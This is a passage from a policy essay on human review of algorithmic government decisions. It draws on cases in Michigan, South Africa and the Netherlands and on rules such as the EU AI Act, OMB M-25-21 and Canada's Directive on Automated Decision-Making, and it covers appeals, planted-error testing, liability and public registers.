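The National Treasury had defended the bank check as the most reliable proof of income available, and said mistakes could be remedied on appeal. A better appeals process would help, but it could not be the only remedy. In March 2023, about 5.7 million of 14 million applications failed. If a tenth of those applicants had appealed, the agency would have had to hold 570,000 hearings for that month's applications alone.

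The government took the case to the Supreme Court of Appeal, which heard it on 25 August 2026. The groups told the judges that the agency rejected 99% of appeals, as Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*. This may only show that the appeal repeated the first decisions, although such a figure would normally suggest that they were sound. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that the Treasury warned the High Court's order could cost up to R139 billion a year, and that the judges questioned whether online applications shut out people without phones or digital skills. The Supreme Court of Appeal had not ruled by late November 2026. An appeal generally suspends a High Court order in South Africa, so the order has probably not yet helped most applicants.

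### What a fresh review needs

The failures in Michigan and South Africa suggest that a reviewer must be able to accept new evidence, including facts that are not in any database, and hear by phone or in person from people who cannot manage online. The reviewer must see the data and the rule behind the first result, and decide whether the claimant is entitled to the benefit, not merely whether the software ran correctly. The reviewer also needs the power to substitute a different result. Reviewers of Australian aged-care decisions can do so only within the rules that bind the algorithm.

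The agency should normally continue payments until the review ends, or at least not collect an alleged debt before then. Bauserman won his case, but the agency had already taken his refund.

The reviewer's independence from the first result matters too. In the Spanish experiment described earlier, people who had judged a case correctly often changed their answer after seeing wrong advice. An appeal officer could therefore record a view of the evidence before looking at the algorithm's output.

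When the evidence is incomplete, the burden of proof can decide a case. An agency that accuses someone of fraud should have to prove it, including the intention to deceive. Failure to answer a questionnaire that the person never read proves neither fraud nor intent. A person who applies for a benefit usually has to show that she qualifies, and she knows facts the agency may not, such as why her sister sent her money. But she should not have to prove that the agency's records are wrong when she cannot see or correct them. Judge Twala called it absurd to make applicants responsible for updating the government's databases.

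The agency should have to prove what its data show and how it used them. The claimant should then explain the facts that only she knows. If the agency cannot explain its result, a reviewer should disregard that result and decide on the remaining evidence.

### Extending one win to everyone

A successful appeal ordinarily changes only one decision, even though a software fault may have affected thousands of people. Michigan tried two of the several ways to help the others.

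The first was the agency's own review, which covered 49,910 people and led to refunds of $20.8 million. The second was a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) that people could claim damages from the state for a violation of due process, because no other adequate remedy existed. Damages mattered because a refund does not compensate someone for the months without the money.

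The class action reached far fewer people than the review. The agency had reversed 43,928 findings. The settlement, which a court approved in January 2024, provided $20 million for about 3,000 people (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). An earlier ruling had limited the class to people from whom the agency first took money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud*, 2022). A deadline that runs from the first seizure is especially harsh on people who do not yet know why their money was taken.

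A court can also strike down the rule itself, as the High Court did in South Africa and the Hague court did with SyRI. Such a ruling protects future applicants without requiring them to sue, but it does not by itself reopen old refusals or lead to back payments. For those remedies, the court has to order the agency to find the people affected, and the agency must have kept records that show which decisions relied on the faulty rule.

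### Whether people find human review fairer

People also care about procedures apart from the result. Most studies that compare a purely human decision with a fully automated one find that people consider the human one fairer. Studies that compare full automation with a person working with an algorithm are less consistent. Two earlier studies found no significant difference when the person only supervised the system. A third found some advantage when the person evaluated the algorithm's advice, but it depended on the task's complexity and how the researchers presented the options.

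In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who let out holiday homes, then asked 223 participants to judge an imaginary city's system for finding illegal rentals. Participants rated a human and an algorithm together as more able and better-intentioned than the algorithm alone. Participants who thought the decision-maker was capable and principled also tended to find the process fairer. Whether the model used fixed rules or probabilities made no clear difference to how principled they thought it was.

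Respondents reacted to a scenario, and none of them lost a home or an income through it. The findings also suggest a risk for claimants, because if an official's presence alone makes a process seem fairer, an agency can gain acceptance by adding an official who changes nothing. Surveys of perceived fairness therefore cannot replace evidence that reviewers correct mistakes.

### The right to contest and the people who never appeal

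Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that American law should give people a right to challenge significant decisions made by AI. They saw contestation as a way to correct errors and respect the people affected. They also stressed that this right can take very different forms. A law may set out each step and deadline or leave the procedure to the organisation, and it may or may not define what counts as a wrong decision.

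A common objection to these rights is that few people use them. Those who do often have more time, confidence and legal help than the rest, so appeals may correct mistakes mainly for the people best able to cope with them. They may also let an agency treat silence as agreement.

Michigan provides unusually good evidence that the lack of an appeal does little to show that a decision was correct. The agency reviewed the cases of people who had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed, according to WXYZ's *Michigan reverses 70 percent of fraud cases, to refund $21M*. About 70% of the findings against them were wrong. The right to contest had therefore failed to protect tens of thousands of people who had a good case.

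The same evidence suggests that the right to appeal had some value, because the few people who appealed mostly won and their cases revealed that the system was failing. The agency could have discovered the failure much earlier if it had treated successful appeals as a warning about similar cases.

A legislature could require agencies to search for such cases. Once a set number of appeals had succeeded on the same ground, the agency would have to stop collecting money in similar cases, re-examine them all and write to the people concerned. Suppose 10,000 people receive the same wrong decision and 5% of them appeal. Individual appeals would help at most 500 people. If 20 successful appeals triggered the duty to search, the agency would also have to re-examine the other 9,500 cases, even if those people did not know they could appeal.

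## Duties on those who build, run and staff the systems

An appeal can correct a decision only after an agency has made it, but the EU's AI Act applies earlier. It places duties on *providers* and *deployers*, the organisations that determine how well a reviewer can work. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system. A welfare agency that buys a model is a deployer, while a city that has its own model built, as Amsterdam did, is both.

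### What the AI Act requires of each

The duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many police tools and the systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system.

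A provider can do most of this through design, for example by showing how often the system is wrong and making the button that reverses a result as easy to find as the one that confirms it. It can do much less about automation bias. On-screen warnings made little difference in the experiments described earlier. The provider also doesn't employ the reviewers, so it cannot give them authority or time.

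The text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It does not mention time, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A regulator who objected to reviewers handling 60 files an hour would have to argue that this pace denies them the necessary support or makes effective oversight impossible.

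Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database. Deployers must generally tell people when they use such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

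The Act requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for many disputes. Under a six-month rule, Teddy Broe, the Michigan claimant whose notices went to an online account he no longer used, could easily have asked for the records after they were deleted. An agency should keep its logs at least until the deadline for appeals has passed.

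### The timetable after the AI Omnibus

Neither article applies yet. High-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a companion to the proposed changes to the GDPR, postponed them shortly before that date. The text that the European Union published in its Official Journal gives these dates:

| High-risk system | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
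|---|---|
| Benefit, police or similar system first used on or after 2 December 2027 | From first use |
| Such a system already in use, with a significant design change after that date | From the change |
| Such a system already in use by public authorities, with no significant change | By 2 August 2030 |
| Such a system already in use by a private body, with no significant change | No fixed date |
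| AI in products such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028, if new |

A welfare agency that launches a model in November 2027 could therefore run it for almost three years before either article applied. The relevant date is when the first unit of a given type and model came into use, so a supplier that sells one copy before the deadline can keep selling identical copies to other agencies until 2030. It is less clear whether retraining a model on new cases counts as a significant design change, although retraining can alter whom the model flags. The rule that two people must confirm a biometric match is part of Article 14, so it is delayed too.

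Lawmakers said the delay was needed mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that will supervise the rules were late. These reasons partly justify a delay for providers, who need to know how regulators will test their products. They are much weaker for staffing, because an agency can train its officials, limit their caseload and authorise them to reject a result without a technical standard.

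The Omnibus also softened Article 4, which since February 2025 had required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to "take measures to support" that knowledge and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Omnibus did not change the stricter wording of Article 26, so from 2027 an agency cannot justify using an untrained reviewer by citing Article 4. Until then, Article 4 is the only one of the Act's general staffing duties in force.

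National authorities will do most of the enforcement. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator, explains that these authorities will supervise systems used by police and border authorities, even where the European Commission's AI Office would otherwise supervise them. Each member state also decides how far it will fine its own public bodies. A country that chooses not to fine them will have to rely on orders, publicity and the courts.

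### Federal and state rules in the United States

American federal agencies have had comparable duties since April 2026. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025 and gave them a year to comply. The memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect. It presumes AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for deciding on benefits, detecting benefit fraud or identifying criminal suspects.

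AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so an agency cannot escape the rules by adding a reviewer, although it can escape Article 22 of the GDPR that way. It could still argue that its officials give the output too little weight for it to be a principal basis for the decision. If it argues this about a use on the list of those presumed to be high-impact, it must put its reasons in writing and publish a summary.

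Agencies must test high-impact AI before use, train operators on the specific system, and ensure suitable human oversight. They must also offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". An agency that cannot meet the minimum practices must stop using the tool, but its chief AI officer can waive any of the practices in writing if compliance would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year, report it to OMB and publish a summary.

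Like the AI Act, the memorandum does not cover software that only follows rules written by people.

In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2026) trace M-25-21 and its predecessor under President Biden to the same decade of work by civil society, industry and academics. Minimum practices for federal AI have therefore survived a change of party. But a memorandum is a White House instruction to federal agencies, so a later administration can rewrite it and a claimant generally cannot enforce it in court.

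State laws tend to be narrower and sometimes more exact. California's SB 1120 of 2024 lets health insurers use AI to review requests for treatment, but only a licensed doctor or another qualified professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. This defines the reviewer's competence more clearly than a requirement for "suitable" oversight does. Under California's SB 524 of 2025, an officer who uses AI to write a police report must sign it to confirm that they reviewed it and that its facts are true. The police must keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the report, so a defence lawyer can compare the two and see whether the officer changed anything.

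### Making oversight something an auditor can check

IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article for privacy professionals, says organisations tend to offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. A chart shows who is responsible but not how they work.

The European Data Protection Supervisor monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. Reviewers need a means of intervening, enough information to judge the output, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role.

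The report's account of Poland shows how an agency can meet the first condition and fail the third. Employment advisers could change the category that software assigned to a jobseeker, but they had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance on when to change it. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade changes because they feared questions from their superiors. This helps explain why staff reportedly changed so few classifications.

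Expertise does not remove the problem either. In a 2023 study that the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, turns such findings into six measures that EU institutions can use to assess themselves. An auditor in any agency could ask for the records that these measures produce, although the checklist is not a test of legal compliance.

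| Measure | Record to ask for | How an agency could adopt it in name only |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum workload per shift | Cases and minutes per reviewer | Set the maximum above the current pace |
| Authority to halt the system | Each use of the power, and what followed | Let staff fear the consequences of using it |
| Two independent reviewers | Both answers, recorded separately | Show the second reviewer the first one's answer |
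| Logged overrides | The advice, the decision and the reason | Count overrides without checking which were right |
| Decisions made without the tool | The same staff's results with and without it | Use only easy cases |
| Planted errors | The share that reviewers caught | Warn reviewers in advance |

The authority to halt the system, unlike the power to override a decision, protects people whose files the reviewer will never see. An official who finds the same mistake in five files can correct those five, but only halting the system will prevent it in the next five hundred. Officials can use this authority only if they know that a tool is involved, so it would be no use to the caseworkers who review British benefit advances without knowing this.

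A second reviewer helps most when the two work separately. Suppose each catches 60% of errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 16% (0.4 × 0.4), so together they catch 84%. But if both read the same misleading screen, the second might catch only 30% of what the first missed, for a total of 72%. A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each wrongly objects to 5% of correct results and their mistakes are unrelated, at least one will object to almost 10%. The agency therefore needs a rule for settling disagreements, as well as twice the reviewing time.

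Some items on the checklist have weaker support. It recommends showing reviewers confidence scores and plain-language reasons, but in experiments neither made a significant difference on average. In a 2021 study of 220 clinicians, which the EDPS cites, clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when they were shown wrong recommendations with simple explanations.

According to the checklist, an institution should not deploy a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. This rule is sensible for software that recommends an outcome, but taken literally it would also rule out most searches for rare events, such as the airline passenger checks in which staff rejected at least five hits in six. Those searches can be useful because people discard most of the results. A better test for them is how much harm a false hit does before someone discards it.

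### A test with planted errors

Airports already plant errors routinely. Threat Image Projection software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows the screener whether they caught the item. This keeps screeners alert when real weapons are rare and measures how many of the fictional ones they miss.

A benefits agency could do something similar with fictional files, or with real files whose recommendation it has altered, as long as it withdraws them before they affect anyone. Planting an error is easiest when the file contains evidence against the recommendation. There is no correct risk score for an individual, but the agency could plant an error by showing a score that belongs to a different family. The software fault in Allegheny County had roughly this effect.

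Suppose the agency plants 200 wrong recommendations over three months and reviewers catch 120, a detection rate of 60%. The standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200, or about 3.5 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 7 points, so the true rate for errors of this kind probably lies between 53% and 67%. This is strong evidence against both the claim that staff catch nearly everything and the claim that they approve whatever they see.

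The test does not show that review makes decisions more accurate, because it leaves out correct recommendations that reviewers wrongly overturn. If the tool is right 90% of the time, overturning 6.7% of its correct recommendations cancels the gain from catching 60% of its errors. The agency should include files in which it knows the recommendation is right, and count both the errors reviewers miss and the correct recommendations they overturn.

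The 7-point margin accounts only for sampling error, and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Whoever writes the test will tend to plant mistakes they already know about, such as a misplaced comma, and miss the ones nobody has thought of. Reviewers who know that tests are under way may also pay closer attention than usual. That extra attention is a benefit if the agency tests all year round, as airports do, but a test run only in the week before an audit will overstate how well reviewers normally catch errors.

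An average can also hide large differences between reviewers. Suppose ten reviewers each received 20 of the planted errors, and five of them caught 18 each while the other five caught six each. The total is still 120, but a claimant's protection depends on which reviewer opens the file. Differences between groups of claimants are also hard to detect when a group is small. If only 20 of the errors concerned disabled claimants, the margin of error for that group would be about 21 percentage points, too wide to show whether reviewers protect them less well.

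There is no obvious pass mark for judging a 60% catch rate. The rate is most useful for comparing ways of working, but even that requires large samples. If the agency halved the workload and reviewers then caught 130 out of 200, the improvement of five percentage points could easily be due to chance.

### Who answers for a wrong decision

These records would help establish why a decision went wrong, but someone still has to answer for it. The official signed the decision, the agency set the conditions, and a supplier may have built the tool.

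The AI Act divides the duties between provider and deployer and places none on the reviewer personally. An agency that adapts a general tool for a high-risk purpose can become the provider. Under the Omnibus, the original supplier must then give the agency documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing, unless the supplier had clearly ruled out such a use. That exception could leave the agency with a provider's duties and little knowledge of the model.

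The GDPR lets people claim damages from the organisation responsible for misusing their data, which will usually be the agency. The EU's new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but they compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for lost benefits. Someone who wrongly loses a benefit will therefore usually have a better claim against the agency than against the company that built the tool.

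When an automated system fails, an official with little control over it can take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*, because the official protects the system and its makers from blame as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside from the force of a crash. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes a sports stadium where two firearms got past an automated security scanner. The failure was blamed on "human error", although the paper attributes such failures mostly to how organisations combine people and machines.

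"A human in the loop" can refer to several different jobs. In *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish nine roles. The examples here apply these roles to a benefits office.

| Role | What an official might do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch an error, an unusual situation or a bias |
| Resilience | Keep payments going when the software fails |
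| Justificatory | Give reasons for the outcome |
| Dignitary | Hear the claimant in person |
| Accountability | Answer for the result |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof that a person took part |
| Friction | Slow the process down before it does harm |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job that software might have replaced |
| Interface | Help claimants deal with the system |

An official needs information, time and authority to correct errors, but can be blamed for them simply because their name is on the file. A moral crumple zone arises when an agency tells the public that its reviewers correct errors but gives them only the means to sign off decisions.

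### A formal account of human involvement

Chiodo and colleagues tried to make such differences precise using the *oracle machine*, a concept from the theory of computation. It is a program that can pause, send a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. The researchers treat the person as that source and count only "real" questions, whose answers can change the set of possible results.

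In *trivial monitoring*, the person can only stop the program or let it finish. In *endpoint action*, the person answers one question at the end, and the answer becomes the result. In *involved interaction*, the person answers several questions along the way. With a route planner, for example, a driver could accept or reject a single route, choose from several, or help plan the journey from the start.

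Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction because each question reveals something about what the program is doing, which makes the process easier to explain. They argue that it also unavoidably makes responsibility harder to assign, because the more often person and program take turns, the harder it is to tell whose contribution caused a bad result.

That conclusion is probably too strong for much administrative software. If the agency has logged the answers and the program always gives the same result for the same answers, an investigator can change one answer, rerun the program and see whether the result changes. The trade-off is more convincing for a long exchange with a language model, where a small change in wording may alter everything that follows.

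The classification also measures how much people influence a result, not whether they have the authority to reject it. Australian aged-care assessors answer many questions that affect a person's funding, so they do far more than trivial monitoring, but they are not allowed to reject the result. A regulator who used only these categories could rate that system well for human involvement.

When nobody can trace the cause of a wrong decision, Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from British cases about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Some workers had inhaled asbestos while working for several employers and could not prove which exposure had made them ill. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. A similar rule for wrong decisions would divide the cost between agency and supplier without requiring the claimant to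 identify the fault.

But Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma the same year, so that a victim could recover the full amount from any one of the employers responsible. That is also the better rule for people who have lost a benefit. They should not receive only half their compensation because the supplier has gone bankrupt. The agency can pay in full and then recover the supplier's share under their contract.

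### Blame without control

Critics of human oversight argue that naming a reviewer shifts the blame to that person without giving them control. The evidence that reviewers lack control is strong. Dutch officials could not see why the childcare benefit model had flagged a family, and managers forbade Polish advisers to disagree with the system.

There is less evidence that reviewers in public agencies then take the blame. The Dutch government resigned over the childcare scandal, Michigan paid for its false fraud findings, and a Spanish court held the Interior Ministry liable after officers lowered a woman's risk rating. Porcha Woodruff lost her case against the detective she sued. Elish's idea may fit drivers and pilots better than benefits officials, who are rarely known to the public.

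A more common danger in administration is that the reviewer's presence protects the system from challenge. An official's involvement can take a decision outside Article 22. In *Haghshenas*, the Canadian visa case, nobody blamed the officer, but the officer's role kept the software out of the court's review, so it never had to be explained.

The usual reply, which has some force, is that a named person keeps the agency answerable because a court can question a person but not a score. Jennifer Coulson was the examiner who matched Robert Williams's face, and her testimony about what she had looked at showed how little the match rested on. Houston's teachers, by contrast, received scores that nobody in the school district could reproduce.

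Naming the reviewer is useful because it gives the claimant a witness. It becomes harmful if the claimant has to prove that this official was at fault, because an official who had one minute per file may have done nothing wrong by the agency's own standards. The agency should be liable whether or not the reviewer was careless. The EDPS similarly recommends responding to a failure by looking for its causes, such as alert overload or poor procedures, rather than for a culprit.

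It also matters which officials the records name. OMB's memorandum requires the person who accepts the risk of a high-impact tool to sign for it. Unlike the reviewer, that person may be able to insist on a lower workload, demand better information from the supplier or refuse the tool. An agency could name the reviewer in the decision letter, so the claimant knows whom to question, and record who approved the tool and who set the number of files reviewers handle per hour.

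## Deciding whether an agency may use an algorithm at all

*Institutional oversight* means control over whether and how an agency uses an algorithm, as opposed to the review and correction of single cases. Some scholars want it to replace human review as the main safeguard. Others think the law should openly let software make some decisions alone.

### Green's argument

Ben Green, who with Yiling Chen ran several of the experiments described earlier, made the best-known case for institutional oversight. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input.

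He argued that all three approaches fail. An agency can avoid a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer, and a person already makes the final decision in most controversial uses. Discretion does not help if people use it badly. For example, London police officers testing live face recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. "Meaningful" input requires reviewers who can disagree with the tool, understand it and weigh all the other information. But explanations rarely help, and automation bias persists after training.

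Green's second criticism is that these policies make bad tools acceptable. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for jobseekers as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it a "second opinion". After Detroit police wrongfully arrested Robert Williams, their chief blamed a "horrible investigation" rather than the software, which he said was wrong 96% of the time.

Green found the same evasion in *Loomis*, where the Wisconsin court approved the use of a risk score partly because the judge would have passed the same sentence without it. There is no reason to show judges a score that may not change any sentence, and if it may change one, the court should have examined whether the score was good enough. Green would object even if human reviewers were perfect, because they would make it harder to oppose a tool that is unjust even when it works as intended.

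In the first stage of Green's two-stage alternative, the agency must justify the tool in writing. Some uses, which for Green include police face recognition, are off limits however accurate the tool is. For other uses, the tool's role depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. Software can largely decide alone if the decision needs little discretion and the tool has passed rigorous, open tests. People should decide without the tool if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the tool is unreliable. In mixed cases, people decide by default, and the agency may add the tool only if research shows that it improves their decisions. That research starts with laboratory tests, first on members of the public and then on practitioners, and monitoring continues after launch.

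In the second stage, the public or an elected body must approve the justification before the agency can use the tool. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments can use surveillance technology only after a public meeting and the council's approval. Federal agencies could publish a proposal and answer public comments, as they do for new regulations.

### An empty procedure, or a useful one

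Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, reached a similar conclusion about EU policy. Human oversight attracts lawyers because it is easy to introduce and observe, but she warned that it could become an "empty procedural shell" that justifies automation without protecting rights. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, use the title term for presenting such empty oversight as public relations. They advise anyone told that a human is in the loop to ask what effect that person has and what evidence supports the claim.

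While Green mostly asks whether human reviewers correct errors, Koulu also values the proportionality and common sense that discretion brings to legal decisions, and the meeting with an official that lets people feel heard. By her standard, a hearing may be worth keeping even if it doesn't lower the error rate, provided the official can act on what they hear.

The field evidence shows that an agency cannot assume people can oversee algorithms, which is a narrower version of Green's first criticism. It is too sweeping to conclude that people cannot do so, because Colorado's child-protection teams appear to have used a score well, and staff in Allegheny County followed wrong scores less often than right ones, which Green acknowledges. The Colorado trial is a good example of the proof Green wants agencies to provide.

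It also exposes a problem with his sequence, because laboratory tests could not have shown whether fewer children would later go to hospital with injuries. An agency that needed such proof before adopting a tool could never obtain it. A legislature could instead approve a limited trial in which the agency withholds the tool from a random half of cases, and require a second approval before general use.

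An agency should also have to justify the practice that the tool would replace. When Amsterdam shelved its fraud model, for example, it went back to caseworkers who had a bias of their own. Democratic approval does not guarantee fairness either, since voters may tolerate a tool that mainly burdens an unpopular minority. The Dutch parliament passed the SyRI law, which the Hague court later found incompatible with human rights.

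### Canada's impact levels

Canada adopted something close to Green's first stage before he proposed it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds most federal departments and covers systems they have developed or bought since April 2020. It applies even to software that only assists an official, so a department cannot avoid it by adding a reviewer. It also applies to software that only follows written rules, which the EU's AI Act does not cover.

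Before launching a system, a Canadian department must complete a questionnaire and publish the results. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* lists 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. The share of risk points a system receives determines its impact level. The table shows the main consequences under the Directive's 2023 text. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that amendments in June 2025 strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials.

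| Impact level | Share of risk points | Expert review | Final decision | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or none) | 0–25% | None | Software may decide alone | None |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | At least one expert | Software may decide alone | None |
| III (high) | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person | Deputy head of the department |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

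A department that earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk can deduct 15% from its risk score. Suppose a system scores 90 out of 169, or 53%, which puts it at Level III. If the department also earns 62 of the 77 points for reducing risk, its risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the system drops to Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. Departments earn these points for useful measures, such as consultation and audit trails, but none of these measures replaces an official who can hear the applicant.

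Under the scoring rules, a department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. On a risk question, a department that never investigated a problem can therefore get a better result than one that investigated and found it.

Compliance was slow at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites a newspaper report that only one assessment had been submitted, by the Treasury Board itself. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports, based on interviews, that later assessments became more thorough when lawyers and subject specialists joined the IT staff. It adds that nearly half of the published assessments concerned the immigration department. More thorough assessments do not establish that the Directive has prevented wrong decisions. Departments also do their own scoring,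 and applicants may see the stakes very differently, as they did with the visitor-visa system.

### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act will require a comparable exercise in the EU, on the same delayed timetable as the Act's other duties for high-risk systems. Before they first use most of these systems, public bodies and private providers of public services must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it will affect and what harm it could do. They must also describe the human oversight and what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must then notify the national supervisory authority, but they do not need its approval.

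This falls well short of Green's proposal. An agency has to describe its reviewers' role but does not have to show that they can perform it, or that the tool is better than the existing process. According to EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), the duty survived pressure to weaken or remove it during the AI Omnibus negotiations. But agencies may refer to their data protection assessments instead of repeating the work, and EDRi worries that this could narrow what they examine. An agency might then check whether a fraud model uses accurate data but overlook how a suspended payment would affect a family.

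### Public registers

An algorithm register is a public database of the systems an authority uses. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020, and by 2024, 69 registers were active worldwide, according to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026).

The early algorithm registers described mostly uncontroversial municipal uses and left out sensitive ones such as welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. The Netherlands has had a national register since December 2022, but a study by Nieuwenhuizen found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. Only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment, and regulators and campaigners found the information of limited use.

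Nieuwenhuizen also found that registers benefited the agencies themselves, because civil servants filling in an entry had to consider whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing its risks. Peljto and colleagues conclude from this and other research that registers work better for internal management than for helping outsiders hold agencies to account.

Other registers have similar gaps. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026) points out that British central government departments must publish records of their algorithmic tools, but that this duty comes from administrative guidance, not statute, and nobody verifies the entries. The EU's database of high-risk systems will have a non-public section for law enforcement, migration and border control, so people will be unable to look up many of the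 tools that could lead to their arrest. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines give logistic regression as an example of a method that is not AI, so under them a tool like Allegheny County's screening score might not have to appear in the database.

Canada published its first federal register in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues analysed all 409 systems in it for *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) and found that departments used 86% of them internally, for efficiency. The entries include details such as capabilities, data sources and suppliers, but little about the discretion and training of the staff who use the systems. A claimant's lawyer could learn from an entry that a tool exists, but not whether the official who used it was free to disagree with its output.

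### Auditors, ombudsmen and parliaments

Outside investigators can check what an agency would rather not publish if they have access to the system. Canada's Directive requires the government to keep the right to test software that a department buys and the right to let outside parties audit it. If Houston's school district had insisted on these rights, it could have checked the secret scores it used to dismiss teachers.

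The expert reviews that the Directive requires before launch are less independent than an audit, because the department picks the experts and may choose a contractor. Independent auditors often arrive late, as Michigan's state auditors did.

Ombudsmen can examine a whole system without waiting for a court case, but they usually cannot compel a remedy. The Australian Ombudsman persuaded two agencies to keep unlawful benefit cancellations on hold, but the health department only "noted" his recommendation on aged-care overrides. Ombudsmen had more success in Finland, where a deputy parliamentary ombudsman found in 2019 that the tax administration's automated decisions lacked an adequate legal basis. That finding helped bring about the Finnish legislation of 2023.

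Parliaments can demand information from every department at once. In a written question recorded by openparliament.ca (2023), a Canadian MP asked each department which impact assessments it had done, how each system had scored and which companies it was paying for AI. The value of such questions depends on how candidly departments answer, and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions gave no figures when an MP asked about its fraud models. A full parliamentary inquiry is harder to deflect. The Dutch inquiry into childcare benefits examined the law, the tax office, ministers and the courts, and the government resigned within weeks of the inquiry's report. By then, families had spent years repaying money they did not owe.

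### Using AI to scrutinise agencies

Most of these controls are expensive because people have to read the records. American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them high-impact. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, suggests that AI could reduce the cost, and argues that courts, legislators and the public could use it themselves to search large records, translate technical material and find the assumptions behind a decision.

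He proposes three changes to American law. Agencies would keep a dossier on each important system, covering its data, error rates for different groups, changes over time and the officials responsible for it. The dossier would also record whether reviewers actually use their discretion, which Canada's register largely omits. An update that significantly changed the results, the reasoning or the people affected would require notice and an explanation, because it may amount to a change in the rule itself. Courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had passed an independent audit, though challengers could still win by finding a specific flaw.

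The second change addresses a gap, since an agency can retrain a model and change whom it flags without announcing it. But it would not have triggered a review of Australia's job-seeker system, where Parliament changed the law and the software was not updated.

The presumption is riskier because if an audit protects an agency in court, the agency has a reason to prefer an undemanding auditor, and the audit could become the kind of empty procedure that Koulu described. Caputo also suggests monitoring how often officials override a tool, although override rates prove little on their own. He accepts that his plan fails if the cost of auditing rises as fast as the complexity of the systems. Agencies could begin to test whether it does by publishing what each audit costs and which errors it finds.

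### Letting software decide alone

Germany and Finland allow some administrative decisions to be made without a person, unlike rules that require one in every decision. Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to fully automate a decision if a legal provision permits it and the law leaves the authority neither discretion nor a margin of judgement in applying vague terms. The authority must still consider relevant facts that a person submits and the automated process would miss.

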